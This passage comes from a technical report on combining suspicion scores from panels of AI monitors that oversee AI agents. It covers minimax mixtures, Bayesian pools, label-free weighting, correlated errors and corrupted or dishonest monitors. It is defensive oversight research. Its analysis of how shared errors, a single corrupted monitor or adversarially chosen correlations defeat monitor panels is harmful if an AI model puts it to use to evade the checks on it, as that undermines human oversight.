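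| Method, using Falcon models | Mean AUROC over 11 generators | Lowest AUROC for any generator |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, average over all pairs | 0.845 | 0.616 |
| MOSAIC with equal weights | 0.901 | 0.675 |
| MOSAIC with capacity-achieving weights | 0.955 | 0.794 |
| Binoculars, best pair for each generator | 0.981 | 0.935 |

A developer needs labelled text from each generator to find the pairs in the last row. But one fixed pair, Falcon-7b and its instruction-tuned version, beat MOSAIC on at least seven of the 11 generators. MOSAIC protects against choosing a bad pair, but it performs slightly worse than a good one.

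An earlier version of the paper used four Llama and Tower models and a wider range of texts, including the Ghostbuster and Binoculars collections and four languages from the M4 collection. Methods that did well on one collection often failed on another. A detector based on a single model's average log loss had an AUROC of 0.994 on Ghostbuster's student essays but 0.598 on the CNN articles in the Binoculars collection. MOSAIC scored 0.911 and 0.993 on the same two sets. Averaged over 12 sets of texts, however, MOSAIC scored 0.880, close to the 0.878 of the best single-model detector. At worst, MOSAIC fell 0.142 short of the best rival on a set, and the single-model detector fell 0.160 short. On a set of academic papers, MOSAIC scored 0.421, which is worse than guessing.

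MOSAIC is less impressive at a fixed false-alarm rate. On RAID's own test set, the earlier version caught 75% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. It caught 95% when the generator always picked its most likely next word, but only 27% when the generator picked at random and also avoided repeating itself. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which several teams caught over 99% of RAID's AI texts at the same false-alarm rate. They had trained their detectors on labelled texts from the same generators and subjects, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much labels can help when the test texts resemble the training texts.

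Light editing can also defeat MOSAIC. Replacing words with synonyms reduced its AUROC on RAID from 0.956 to 0.681. Inserting invisible characters reduced its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate to under 1%.

### Adding models, good and bad

Dubois and colleagues started by combining Llama-2-7b and its chat version, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.941 on RAID. Adding TowerBase-7B, which is about as capable in English as the Llama models, raised this only to 0.942. Adding the larger TowerBase-13B raised it to 0.956. At a 5% false alarm rate, the four-model version detected 77% of GPT-4's text, up from 64% with the two-model version, but detection of text from MPT, a weaker model, fell from 64% to 62%. The four-model version also used TowerBase-13B instead of Llama-2-7b as its reference model, which may explain some of the gain.

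The choice of reference model can matter more than any other part of the method. On Russian text from M4, the AUROC was 0.915 with TowerBase-13B as the reference and 0.432 with Llama-2-7b-chat. Dubois and colleagues choose the model with the lowest log loss on human texts, or the largest model if they have no such texts. MOSAIC therefore needs no examples of AI text, but it works best with some examples of human text. A developer monitoring agents might use a log of ordinary agent actions in the same way.

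Adding a poor model to the mixture makes detection worse. Adding a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts each word from its overall frequency, lowered the AUROC on one set of news articles from 0.971 to 0.898. The capacity-achieving weights are larger for models whose predictions the others can't reproduce, even when those predictions are bad. Combining four variants of a single model also worked badly, with a mean AUROC of about 0.63 on RAID.

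In theory the mixture should work best when one of its members wrote the text, because that member's predictions are then exactly right. Dubois and colleagues tested this with texts by Falcon-40b and Llama-2-7b, each of which was in the panel that judged its texts. The AUROCs were good, at 0.965 and 0.986, but no better than those for several generators outside the panels. Having the generator in the panel therefore gave no visible advantage, and MOSAIC's success probably depends more on the general quality of its predictions than on the minimax guarantee.

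### Capacity-achieving weights against equal weights

In the Falcon results, capacity-achieving weights beat equal weights for all 11 generators, by 0.055 on average. The difference ranged from 0.008 for Llama's chat model to 0.136 for MPT. It was above 0.11 for GPT-2, Mistral and MPT, whose texts were hardest for MOSAIC to detect, and 0.079 for GPT-4. For the other seven generators it was below 0.04.

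This is good evidence that the weights can help, but all 11 comparisons use the same four language models and the same 1,000 human texts, so they are much weaker evidence than 11 independent comparisons would be. The earlier version of the paper includes a variant labelled "unif", which apparently uses equal weights and did nearly as well. The mean AUROC over the 12 sets of texts was 0.880 with capacity-achieving weights and 0.874 with the variant. The capacity-achieving weights did better on five sets, worse on four and the same on three. The variant's largest shortfall against rival methods was slightly smaller, at 0.134 compared with 0.142. These results come from a different panel and different texts, so it is hard to say how large a gain to expect in general.

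The gain may not extend to monitors that give one suspicion score per action. MOSAIC averages its score over hundreds of tokens, each with tens of thousands of possible outcomes. For a single yes-or-no verdict, only the lowest and highest scores matter, so there is much less information for setting the weights.

### What a test on agent monitors would have to measure

Neither Granese and colleagues nor Dubois and colleagues tested the weights on monitors of AI agents. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the mixture could be useful beyond text detection but leave this to future work.

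A useful test would run one panel of monitors over one set of agent actions and combine their scores using the minimax mixture, the mean, the median and the highest score. The highest score is the most important comparison, because the minimax report ranks actions in almost the same order if one monitor scores nearly everything close to zero. The test should also include the best single monitor for each kind of misconduct, chosen using labels, as the benchmark for regret.

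The main result should be the detection rate for each kind of misconduct at a low false-alarm rate, such as 1% of ordinary actions or less. An average over all kinds would hide the failures that minimax regret is meant to limit. For example, NSS would have had a mean AUROC of 0.93 over the 13 alterations that included Square Attack. The tests should include some kinds of misconduct that nobody had in mind when building the monitors.

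The test should also measure log loss, since the guarantee covers log loss and not detection rates. This would show how often the true frequency of misconduct lies outside the range of the monitors' scores, where the guarantee fails, and whether correcting overconfident scores matters more than choosing the weights. Adding a near-copy of one monitor, and then a broken one, would show how each rule performs with a bad panel.

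Such a test needs far more misconduct than developers usually have on record. Suppose one rule misses 15% of cases and another misses 20%, and they disagree on 9% of cases. The researchers would need about 280 cases of misconduct to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had 52 real cases for its gatekeeper. The researchers would have to stage most of the cases, and use several ways of staging them, because the staging affected miss rates so much in Griffin and colleagues' study.

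## Bayesian weights, assumed or estimated from agreement

Unlike the minimax mixture, Bayesian methods use a developer's beliefs about its monitors, either by averaging the monitors' probabilities or by multiplying the evidence they provide. For the posted script, the choice between averaging and multiplying can matter more than the beliefs.

### Averaging and multiplying

Averaging suits a developer who thinks one monitor is right but doesn't know which. The developer gives monitor k a probability w_k of being right and reports q = Σ w_k p_k, which statisticians call a linear pool. If E has a 10% chance of being right and the other four have 22.5% each, the developer reports 0.117 for the posted script. The minimax mixture is also a linear pool, but its weights come from the least favourable prior instead of the developer's beliefs.

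Multiplying suits a developer who regards each report as a separate piece of evidence. The developer starts from the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are misconduct, and converts it to odds. Each report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report if the action is misconduct divided by its probability if the action is innocent. This is valid only under conditional independence, the assumption that once the truth is fixed, one monitor's error says nothing about another's. If the scores are also calibrated and every monitor started from the same base rate π, the result is

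logit(q) = logit(π) + Σ [logit(p_k) − logit(π)].

For the posted script, the combined score depends mostly on the base rate π. The five scores combine to 0.04 if one action in ten is misconduct, to 0.97 if one in 50 is, and to more than 0.999999 if one in 1,000 is. At one in 1,000, even A's 0.02 is twenty times the base rate, so all five scores are evidence of misconduct. At one in ten, four of the five are evidence against it. Multiplying raw scores like this is risky because a developer rarely knows what base rate a language model's score of 0.02 reflects. Flags at a fixed threshold are safer because their likelihood ratios depend only on detection and false-alarm rates.

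A third rule, the logarithmic pool, averages the log-odds with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights it gives 0.083 for the posted script, against 0.204 for the linear pool, because scores near 0 or 1 have more influence on a log scale. A single score of 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, so one monitor stuck at 0 would suppress every alarm. If all the monitors report the same score, both pools return that score. Multiplication in that case gives a result further from the base rate, because it treats each report as additional evidence.

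### When two monitors both flag an action

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is misconduct, and two monitors each flag 90% of misconduct and 5% of other actions. A flag from one monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds of misconduct from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of only 1.8%. If both monitors flag the action, the probability depends on how their errors are related. Here are the expected numbers for a million actions, of which 1,000 are misconduct.

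| Relation between the monitors | Misconduct that both flag | Innocent actions that both flag | Probability of misconduct if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
| Copies of one monitor | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

A second flag from a copy adds nothing. A developer who wrongly assumes independence would overstate the probability nearly fourteenfold.

Almost all the difference comes from the false alarms. Two monitors that each detect 90% of misconduct must both detect between 80% and 90% of it, however their errors are related. Their joint false-alarm rate could be anything from zero to 5%, but the developer can estimate it from ordinary traffic. If both monitors together flag the same 1% of innocent actions, the probability of misconduct when both flag is between 7% and 8%, however much their misses overlap. Ordinary traffic helps much less when neither monitor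 flags, because the share of misconduct that both miss could be anywhere between zero and 10%, and a log of innocent actions contains no information about it.

This calculation assumes the 90% detection rate, but a developer without a validation set would have to get that figure elsewhere.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

One possible source is the pattern of agreement among the monitors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patient records, where nobody may know the true answer. They estimated each observer's error rates with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which for a panel of monitors works like this:

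1. Guess which actions are misconduct, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as the truth, and compute the base rate and each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability that each action is misconduct, by multiplying likelihood ratios.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the first guess, until the figures stop changing.

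The observed reports never become less probable under the estimated rates from one round to the next. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the algorithm often settles on a solution that is only locally best, so a poor first guess can lead to poor estimates.

Their own spectral method avoids the guess. In a simple case, half of all actions are misconduct and each monitor is as accurate on misconduct as on other actions. Let x_i = 2a_i − 1, where a_i is monitor i's accuracy. If errors are independent, the share of actions on which monitors i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is x_i x_j.

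Suppose monitors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of actions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64.

Monitor 1 therefore has x₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives accuracies of 80% for monitor 2 and 70% for monitor 3. For larger panels, Parisi and colleagues put the covariances of all the pairs in a matrix and use its leading eigenvector to rank the monitors and weight their votes.

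However, x₁ could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the data equally well if every action's true label is flipped. To choose between the two solutions, Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most of the classifiers are better than random. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) makes the same assumption and extends the method to estimate detection and false-alarm rates separately. The assumption is usually reasonable for weak monitors, but it is harder to defend if most of the panel may be dishonest.

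Raw agreement is also misleading when misses and false alarms are not equally common. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) shows that an earlier formula based only on pairwise agreement is wrong in general for this reason. For example, if three useless monitors each flag a random 5% of actions, any two of them agree on 90.5% of actions, and the calculation above gives each an accuracy of 95%. That figure is correct when misconduct is very rare, but the monitors detect only 5% of it.

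Corrada-Emmanuel uses the frequencies of all eight voting patterns to derive an exact solution for three yes-or-no classifiers with independent errors. If the errors are not independent, the solution sometimes contains the square root of a negative number, which shows that the assumption is false. This check is not reliable, though. In three tests on 1,000 items, 400 of which belonged to the first class, the method estimated 362 in one test, gave an impossible answer in another, and estimated 211 in the third.

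### Why rare misconduct weakens the estimates

Let s be a monitor's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.85 for the two monitors above. Parisi and colleagues' formula implies that two monitors with independent errors both flag an action more often than chance would predict, by

π(1 − π) s_i s_j.

This excess is 18% of actions if half of all actions are misconduct, and 0.07% if 1 in 1,000 are. To estimate it with a standard error of a tenth of its size, a developer would need about 90 actions in the first case and about 560,000 in the second.

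A large company may well have 560,000 actions on record, but a longer log would not correct for shared false alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, they flag the same 0.25% of innocent actions. If they share a few quirks and the figure is 0.32%, their agreement beyond chance doubles, and the method attributes the shared false alarms to shared skill at detection, which inflates its estimate of s. A monitor's detection rate is its overall flag rate plus (1 − π)s, and its false-alarm rate is its overall flag rate minus πs. When π is 1 in 1,000, an error in s therefore passes almost entirely into the detection rate. Only a thousandth of it reaches the false-alarm rate, which the developer could have measured from traffic anyway.

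When misconduct is rare, a developer can usually rule out the reversed solution, because it would mean that 99.9% of actions are misconduct. Ruling it out requires data on how often three monitors flag together, since data on pairs alone do not distinguish the two solutions.

Majority voting, and any method that starts from a majority vote, has a related weakness. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, point out that a vote can be accurate overall and still miss a rare class, because some annotators are reliable only on the common one. They give a condition under which a large crowd's vote becomes correct for every class. If specialists in a rare class recognise it more than 90% of the time and everyone else almost never does, the condition requires specialists to make up more than about 56% of the crowd. In a panel with one specialist for each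 kind of misconduct, the share is far lower. Their own model gives each annotator a separate ability for each class, and it detected rare classes at the highest rate among the methods they compared on 33 collections of human labels.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Three recent studies test label-free weights on panels of language models, using questions or judgments where right and wrong answers are both common.

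Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models on 1,560 questions about science, law, mathematics and everyday situations. They used EM to estimate each model's reliability from half of the questions, without the correct answers, and tested the resulting weights on the other half.

| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
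| Equal-weight average of answer distributions | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To identify it | 75.0% |
| Same rule as the jury, with weights from labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Jury, with weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The jury did at least as well as the version with labels. The difference of 0.6 points, averaged by question, could be due to chance. The weights mattered most when at least one model had the right answer but that answer was not the clear favourite. The jury was right on 55.5% of those questions, compared with 37.2% for equal weights and 6.2% for majority voting.

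Most of these questions had several possible wrong answers, so models that erred independently often gave different ones, and agreement was a good sign of truth. Yes-or-no monitoring is harder because two monitors that are both wrong always agree. This is why Rozza and colleagues' proof that agreement determines the reliabilities requires at least three possible answers. Their jury's average confidence in its chosen answers was also 99.1%, far above its accuracy, so a developer could not use its probabilities directly to set an alarm threshold. One likely reason for this overconfidence is that the models shared wrong answers more often than independence predicts.

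*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) weights each judge by its average agreement with the rest of the panel. Four language models graded 900 pieces of code and summaries, and the researchers compared the grades with automatic measures of similarity to a reference text. The individual judges' correlations with these measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The plain mean of the judges' grades had a correlation of 0.238. Weighting by agreement raised it to 0.246, a negligible gain, and a Dawid–Skene model reached only 0.178.

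The weights were more useful as protection against broken judges. Apartsin and Aperstein added one judge that graded at random, one that always gave the same grade and one whose grades ran opposite to quality. The plain mean fell to 0.126, but the agreement-weighted score was still 0.228. The protection failed when five judges shared an error and only four were good. The five formed the consensus and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

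The third study, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), drops the independence assumption. It uses a model from the physics of magnets, in which each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. In one invented example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree, and judge 2 usually differs from both. Judge 1 votes no, and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. Multiplying likelihood ratios based on each judge's true error rates gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is yes. Including the couplings lowers that probability to 3.8%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no.

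Ten language models then judged whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. The table gives the accuracy of four ways to combine their verdicts without labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
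| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence between the judges raised the weighted vote's accuracy by six to ten percentage points. On two of the three tasks, this was a larger gain than weighting the judges had produced. This is the best evidence of the three that a developer should not treat AI monitors as independent. But the method would be difficult to copy. With ten judges, the version with separate couplings has 55 parameters for each answer, and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items. In a log of 3,000 actions with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have about three cases of misconduct from which to estimate the 55 parameters for that answer.

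### What a wrong prior costs

A linear pool and the minimax mixture both guard against uncertainty about which monitor is right. Which to use depends on whether the developer has a prior worth using. The table shows how different priors would affect the result for the posted script, assuming either A or E is right. The last column shows when each prior leads to lower average regret than the minimax report over many such disagreements.

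| Weight on E | Report | Regret if A is right | Regret if E is right | Better than minimax on average if E is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 2.87 | in less than 17% of cases |
| 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.06 | 1.69 | in less than 26% of cases |
| 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.15 | 1.16 | in less than 33% of cases |
| 0.473 (minimax) | 0.436 | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |
| 0.80 | 0.724 | 1.17 | 0.09 | in more than 64% of cases |

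An inaccurate prior can still do better than minimax. A developer who gives E a 10% chance of being right has lower average regret than under minimax if the true figure is 25%. But if the true figure is 50%, this developer's average regret is 0.87, compared with 0.48 under minimax. Using weights w when the true frequencies are v adds D(q_v||q_w) to the average loss, by the identity behind the redundancy–capacity theorem.

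A rough prior is the better choice if the developer has some experience with E and expects thousands of routine disagreements, because the average result then matters most. Minimax is more attractive if the agent is new and a single missed leak would be a disaster, because it limits regret to 0.48 rather than 1.69.

### Independence and specialists

Unlike a mixture, multiplication can give a higher probability than any single monitor does. If both monitors in the two-monitor example flag an action, and the developer converts each flag to a calibrated probability of 1.8%, the minimax mixture is also 1.8%. If the monitors' errors are independent, the true probability is 24%, and reporting 1.8% adds 0.44 to the expected log loss. If the monitors are copies, reporting 24% adds 0.21.

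A developer who can't tell which assumption is right can apply minimax regret to the assumptions instead of to the monitors. The two candidate probabilities are 1.8% and 24%, and the formula for two outcomes gives a report of 11%. The extra loss is at most 0.07, whether the monitors are independent, copies or anything in between. This seems better than using either method alone, because it uses the rates the developer knows and hedges only on the dependence. But the developer needs those rates, and someone must have measured the detection rate on labelled misconduct.

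Agreement-based weights have a different weakness in that they can penalise specialists. If only one monitor recognises some kind of misconduct, it disagrees with the others whenever that misconduct occurs. Without labels, it can't be distinguished from a monitor that raises false alarms at random. The weighting that protected Apartsin and Aperstein's panel from broken judges would therefore also reduce E's weight if E were the only monitor able to recognise leaks. The minimax mixture gives E nearly half the weight whether E is a specialist or a source of false alarms.

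*Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (Alves, Almeida and Pimentel, 2026) gives a formula that shows how a majority vote fails here. The vote's error rate equals the average error rate of its members, minus the rate at which members dissent when the majority is right, plus the rate at which they dissent when it is wrong. If four of five monitors miss a leak, their average error is 0.8, and the one dissenter adds 0.2 because the majority is wrong, so the vote's error is 1. Dissent makes the vote's error lower than the members' average only where the majority is right, and a developer needs labels to know where that is.

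Alves and colleagues provide the closest available comparison of average and worst-case performance for label-free weights. They studied searches for unknown particles, where physicists also lack examples of what they hope to find. They tested individual detectors and combinations of them, including combinations with spectral weights, on seven hypothetical signals. The combinations usually did worse than the best single detector for a given signal, but their performance was more consistent across signals. None of the combinations used minimax weights, so the results support combining detectors but not any particular way of weighting them.

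### Equal weights are also a prior

In a linear pool of five monitors, equal weights amount to a belief that E has a 20% chance of being right, though developers often choose them because they seem to assume nothing. Counting the monitors differently changes that chance, even if the developer has learned nothing about E's reliability. If A and B run on the same model and the developer counts them as one monitor, E's chance rises to 25% and the report for the posted script goes from 0.204 to 0.25. If all four low scores come from one model, and the developer gives that model and E equal weight, the report is 0.465.

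Using equal weights in a majority vote amounts to assuming that every monitor has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate. Few panels meet this assumption, and in Rozza and colleagues' test, replacing equal weights with estimated ones added 5.5 points.

Equal weights still have a practical advantage because the developer does not have to estimate them. Rozza and colleagues note that equal weights are often competitive in the older literature on pooling experts' opinions, and Apartsin and Aperstein's panel of working judges gained almost nothing from better weights. When misconduct is rare and the log is short, estimated weights could easily be worse than equal ones. A developer who uses equal weights should first decide which monitors count as separate, since that decision can change the report more than any later adjustment of the weights.

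## Monitors that fail together or are corrupted

No choice of weights helps if every monitor makes the same mistake. If all five monitors score a leak at 0.02, every mixture of their scores is 0.02 too. A monitor can also be corrupted, meaning that a software fault, an attack or its own dishonesty makes it report something other than its honest estimate. A developer who gives weight to a corrupted monitor may be relying on a meaningless number.

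### How much averaging can help

Averaging reduces error because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but shared mistakes do not. Suppose each of n monitors has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many monitors the developer adds. The effective number of monitors, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent monitors that would give the same variance, and it can't exceed 1/ρ.

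For example, if each monitor's error has a standard deviation of 0.20, averaging five independent monitors reduces it to 0.089. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces it only to 0.155, the same as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Averaging a hundred such correlated monitors would still leave it at 0.142.

The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If all the monitors underrate misconduct that looks like routine work, averaging does not reduce this shared bias.

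### Evidence from panels of language models

Most measurements come from AI judges, which are language models that grade text or check answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. No panel with that correlation, however large, could be worth more than 2.6.

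Kohli estimated that if nine judges had the same error rates as the real ones but made their errors independently, their majority vote would be about 94% accurate. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time.

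Some of these errors are debatable, because the majority view of 100 people was counted as the right answer and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the first set. Weighting the judges by accuracy or by the Dawid–Skene method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. Both methods treat errors as independent, so this result is consistent with the gains Balasubramanian and colleagues made by modelling how judges vote together.

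*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 judge configurations that was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

Apollo Research found a similar pattern among monitors of coding agents. Averaging severity grades from different models consistently beat running one model several times, because repeated runs cancel a model's random variation but not its bias. The correlation between two models' errors (their grades minus the reference grades) was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 within the GPT family. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging two monitors reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.12 independent ones. The Gemini models showed no comparable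 family pattern.

All of Apollo's best panels combined models from different providers, but the gains were small. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo chose these panels on the same data it used to score them, so the true gains are probably smaller.

Voting among judges that are already good may add almost nothing. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), *SLMJURY*, small models checked answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning against a reference. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge panels from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The gain of 0.06 points is about half the standard error of either figure. One reason may be that better models tend to make the same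 mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across several hundred models. Two of those models, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested combinations of 12 monitors for detecting code that passes ordinary tests but fails on specially chosen inputs. All 12 used GPT-4.1-mini, with different prompts or fine-tuning. The best trio of different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor did, and it also performed well on a second dataset. A developer without labels could not have identified that trio, but could still expect three different monitors to be a better choice than three copies.

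Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, repeated the exercise with 24 monitors from nine model families. Panels with better members gained less over their best member. On new data, no method of choosing panels by their members' correlations beat the single best monitor. Among equally able partners, choosing one from another family made no measurable difference to detection.

Jha also explains why low correlation is a poor guide to choosing monitors. Two monitors' scores on misconduct can agree because both recognise the same cases or because both make the same errors. The gains from combining monitors were smaller when they recognised more of the same cases and slightly larger when they shared more errors, so total agreement predicted almost nothing about the gains. Weak monitors often disagree because they make different errors.

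Apollo and Jha reach different conclusions about mixing families, but Apollo mostly compared different models with repeated runs of one model, while Jha compared partners from the same family with partners from other families. In Jha's pool of 22 monitors, those from the same family agreed significantly more than others did, but the difference was no longer significant after he added two more. The evidence therefore supports replacing duplicate monitors with different ones more strongly than it supports paying extra for a monitor only because another company made it.

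### When an opponent chooses the correlation

Without labels, a developer can't measure how often monitors miss the same misconduct, but one option is to assume the worst case. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues do this in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* for a panel of equally reliable advisers who each give a yes-or-no recommendation. The developer knows the base rate and each adviser's error rates, while an opponent chooses how the advisers' errors are related.

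The best rule, which economists call a random dictator, is to pick one adviser at random and follow its recommendation. For a large enough panel, it is the only optimal rule under three criteria. It minimises the worst-case chance of error and the worst-case regret, measured against an observer who sees the same recommendations and also knows the correlation. It also maximises the worst-case ratio of the developer's chance of being right to that observer's.

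If the objective is worst-case loss, the opponent makes every adviser a copy of the others. The panel then contains no more information than one adviser, so no rule can do better than following one. If the objective is regret, copies are harmless, because the observer can't do better than one adviser either. The opponent instead looks for a pattern that the observer can decode but the developer can't.

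Suppose 20 monitors each detect 90% of misconduct and flag 5% of innocent actions. Suppose also that both kinds of error matter equally overall, for example because misconduct is one action in 1,000 and a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The opponent could arrange the flags like this:

| Truth | Monitors that flag | How often | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 20 of 20 | 80% | Right |
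| Misconduct | 10 of 20 | 20% | Wrong |
| Innocent | 0 of 20 | 91% | Right |
| Innocent | 11 of 20 | 9% | Wrong |

On average, 18 monitors flag misconduct and one flags an innocent action, which matches their individual rates. Any given number of flags occurs only with misconduct or only with innocent actions, so an observer who knew the pattern would always be right. A majority vote misses 20% of misconduct and flags 9% of innocent actions, for a regret of 14.5%. A random dictator misses 10% and flags 5%, for a regret of 7.5%.

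The opponent can't make the random dictator do worse, because its chance of flagging an action equals the share of monitors that flag it, and the monitors' individual rates determine the average of that share. Any other rule flags more or less often than the random dictator for some numbers of flags, and the opponent can exploit the difference. Arieli and colleagues give an extreme case with monitors only slightly better than chance, where the opponent can make a majority vote wrong almost every time while the observer is always right.

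A developer can report a probability instead of drawing lots. Guo and Kong (2024) point out in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that if the loss is the distance between the reported probability and the truth, the best report is the share of advisers who say yes. One of the five monitors flagged the posted script, so the report would be 0.20. The minimax mixture gives E much more weight because it allows for the possibility that only E is right, whereas in Guo and Kong's setting every monitor is equally reliable.

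Small panels are an exception for regret, because the theorem requires at least 20 monitors at the error rates above. With two monitors, the rule given by Arieli and colleagues' formula treats an action that only one of them flags as misconduct two times in three. The largest regret is then 3.3%, compared with 5% for a random dictator. The rule favours flagging because a miss by one monitor is twice as common as a false alarm.

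Known error rates are a strong assumption for a developer without a validation set. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) shows that if nothing is known about two advisers' reliability or how they are related, no rule can keep worst-case regret below 0.5, and always following the first adviser achieves 0.5. Guo and Kong prove a similar result for squared error. If the base rate and the error rates are all unknown, the best report is 0.50 whatever the advisers say. To get a useful guarantee, a developer must therefore assume something about how good the monitors are.

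### Contamination and breakdown points

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of corrupted data in 1964. In it, each report is honest with probability 1 − α and arbitrary with probability α, and the analyst can't tell which are which. An arbitrary report may be a constant, random noise or a number an opponent chose to do the most damage.

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. If reports can be any number, a single corrupted report is enough to do this to the mean. For the median, at least half the reports must be corrupted, because otherwise the median lies within the range of the honest reports.

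Suspicion scores range from 0 to 1, so corrupting one monitor in five can shift the mean by at most 0.20, though this can still move an action across an alarm threshold. One corrupted monitor can raise the maximum to 1, but to keep it low an opponent must corrupt every monitor that noticed the misconduct.

The table shows what happens to the posted script when one or two monitors report 0 or 1 instead of their original scores. With a single score per monitor, the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all the reports, is the ordinary median.

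| Corrupted reports | Mean | Median and geometric median | Maximum | Minimax mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.204 | 0.030 | 0.90 | 0.436 |
| A reports 1 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| A and B report 1 | 0.596 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.535 |
| A reports 0 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.90 | 0.411 |
| A and B report 0 | 0.196 | 0.030 | 0.90 | 0.411 |
| E reports 0 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| D and E report 0 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.011 |

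The median resists false alarms best. If all five monitors would score a routine action at 0.02 but one is corrupted and reports 1, the median stays at 0.02, while the mean rises to 0.216 and the minimax mixture to 0.525. The median also stays at 0.02 if two monitors are corrupted.

For the posted script, however, two corrupted monitors raise the median from 0.03 to 0.90, although they are less than half of the panel. The median is still within the range of the honest scores, as the theory requires, but the scores of the honest monitors, C, D and E, range from 0.03 to 0.90. The two corrupted monitors and E form a majority. The median is therefore reliable only if the honest monitors roughly agree.

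The median also ignores a correct warning from a single monitor. If only E detects the leak, the median is 0.03 whether E reports 0.05 or 1. If E's score of 0.90 is right, reporting 0.03 has a regret of 2.83, compared with 0.48 for the minimax mixture. But if E is corrupted and the script is harmless, the developer wants E to be ignored.

No formula can do both, because the five scores are the same in the two cases. A developer who uses a median assumes that most monitors are roughly right about every action, which is false for a panel of specialists.

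If E itself is corrupted and reports 0, none of the rules can recover the warning, because the highest remaining score is 0.05. The only protection is a second monitor that can recognise the same misconduct and is unlikely to fail in the same way.

Guo and Kong allow for both corruption and unknown correlation. They show that if k of n yes-or-no advisers may be corrupt, and k is not too large, the best rule for absolute error is to discard the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. For the 90% and 5% error rates above, with the two kinds of error equally important, the largest regret rises from 7.5% with no corrupt advisers to 10% if a fifth of them are corrupt. On a panel of five with one corrupt member, the rule discards a lone flag and reports 0, so it too would ignore a flag from E alone.

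### A geometric median for AI judges

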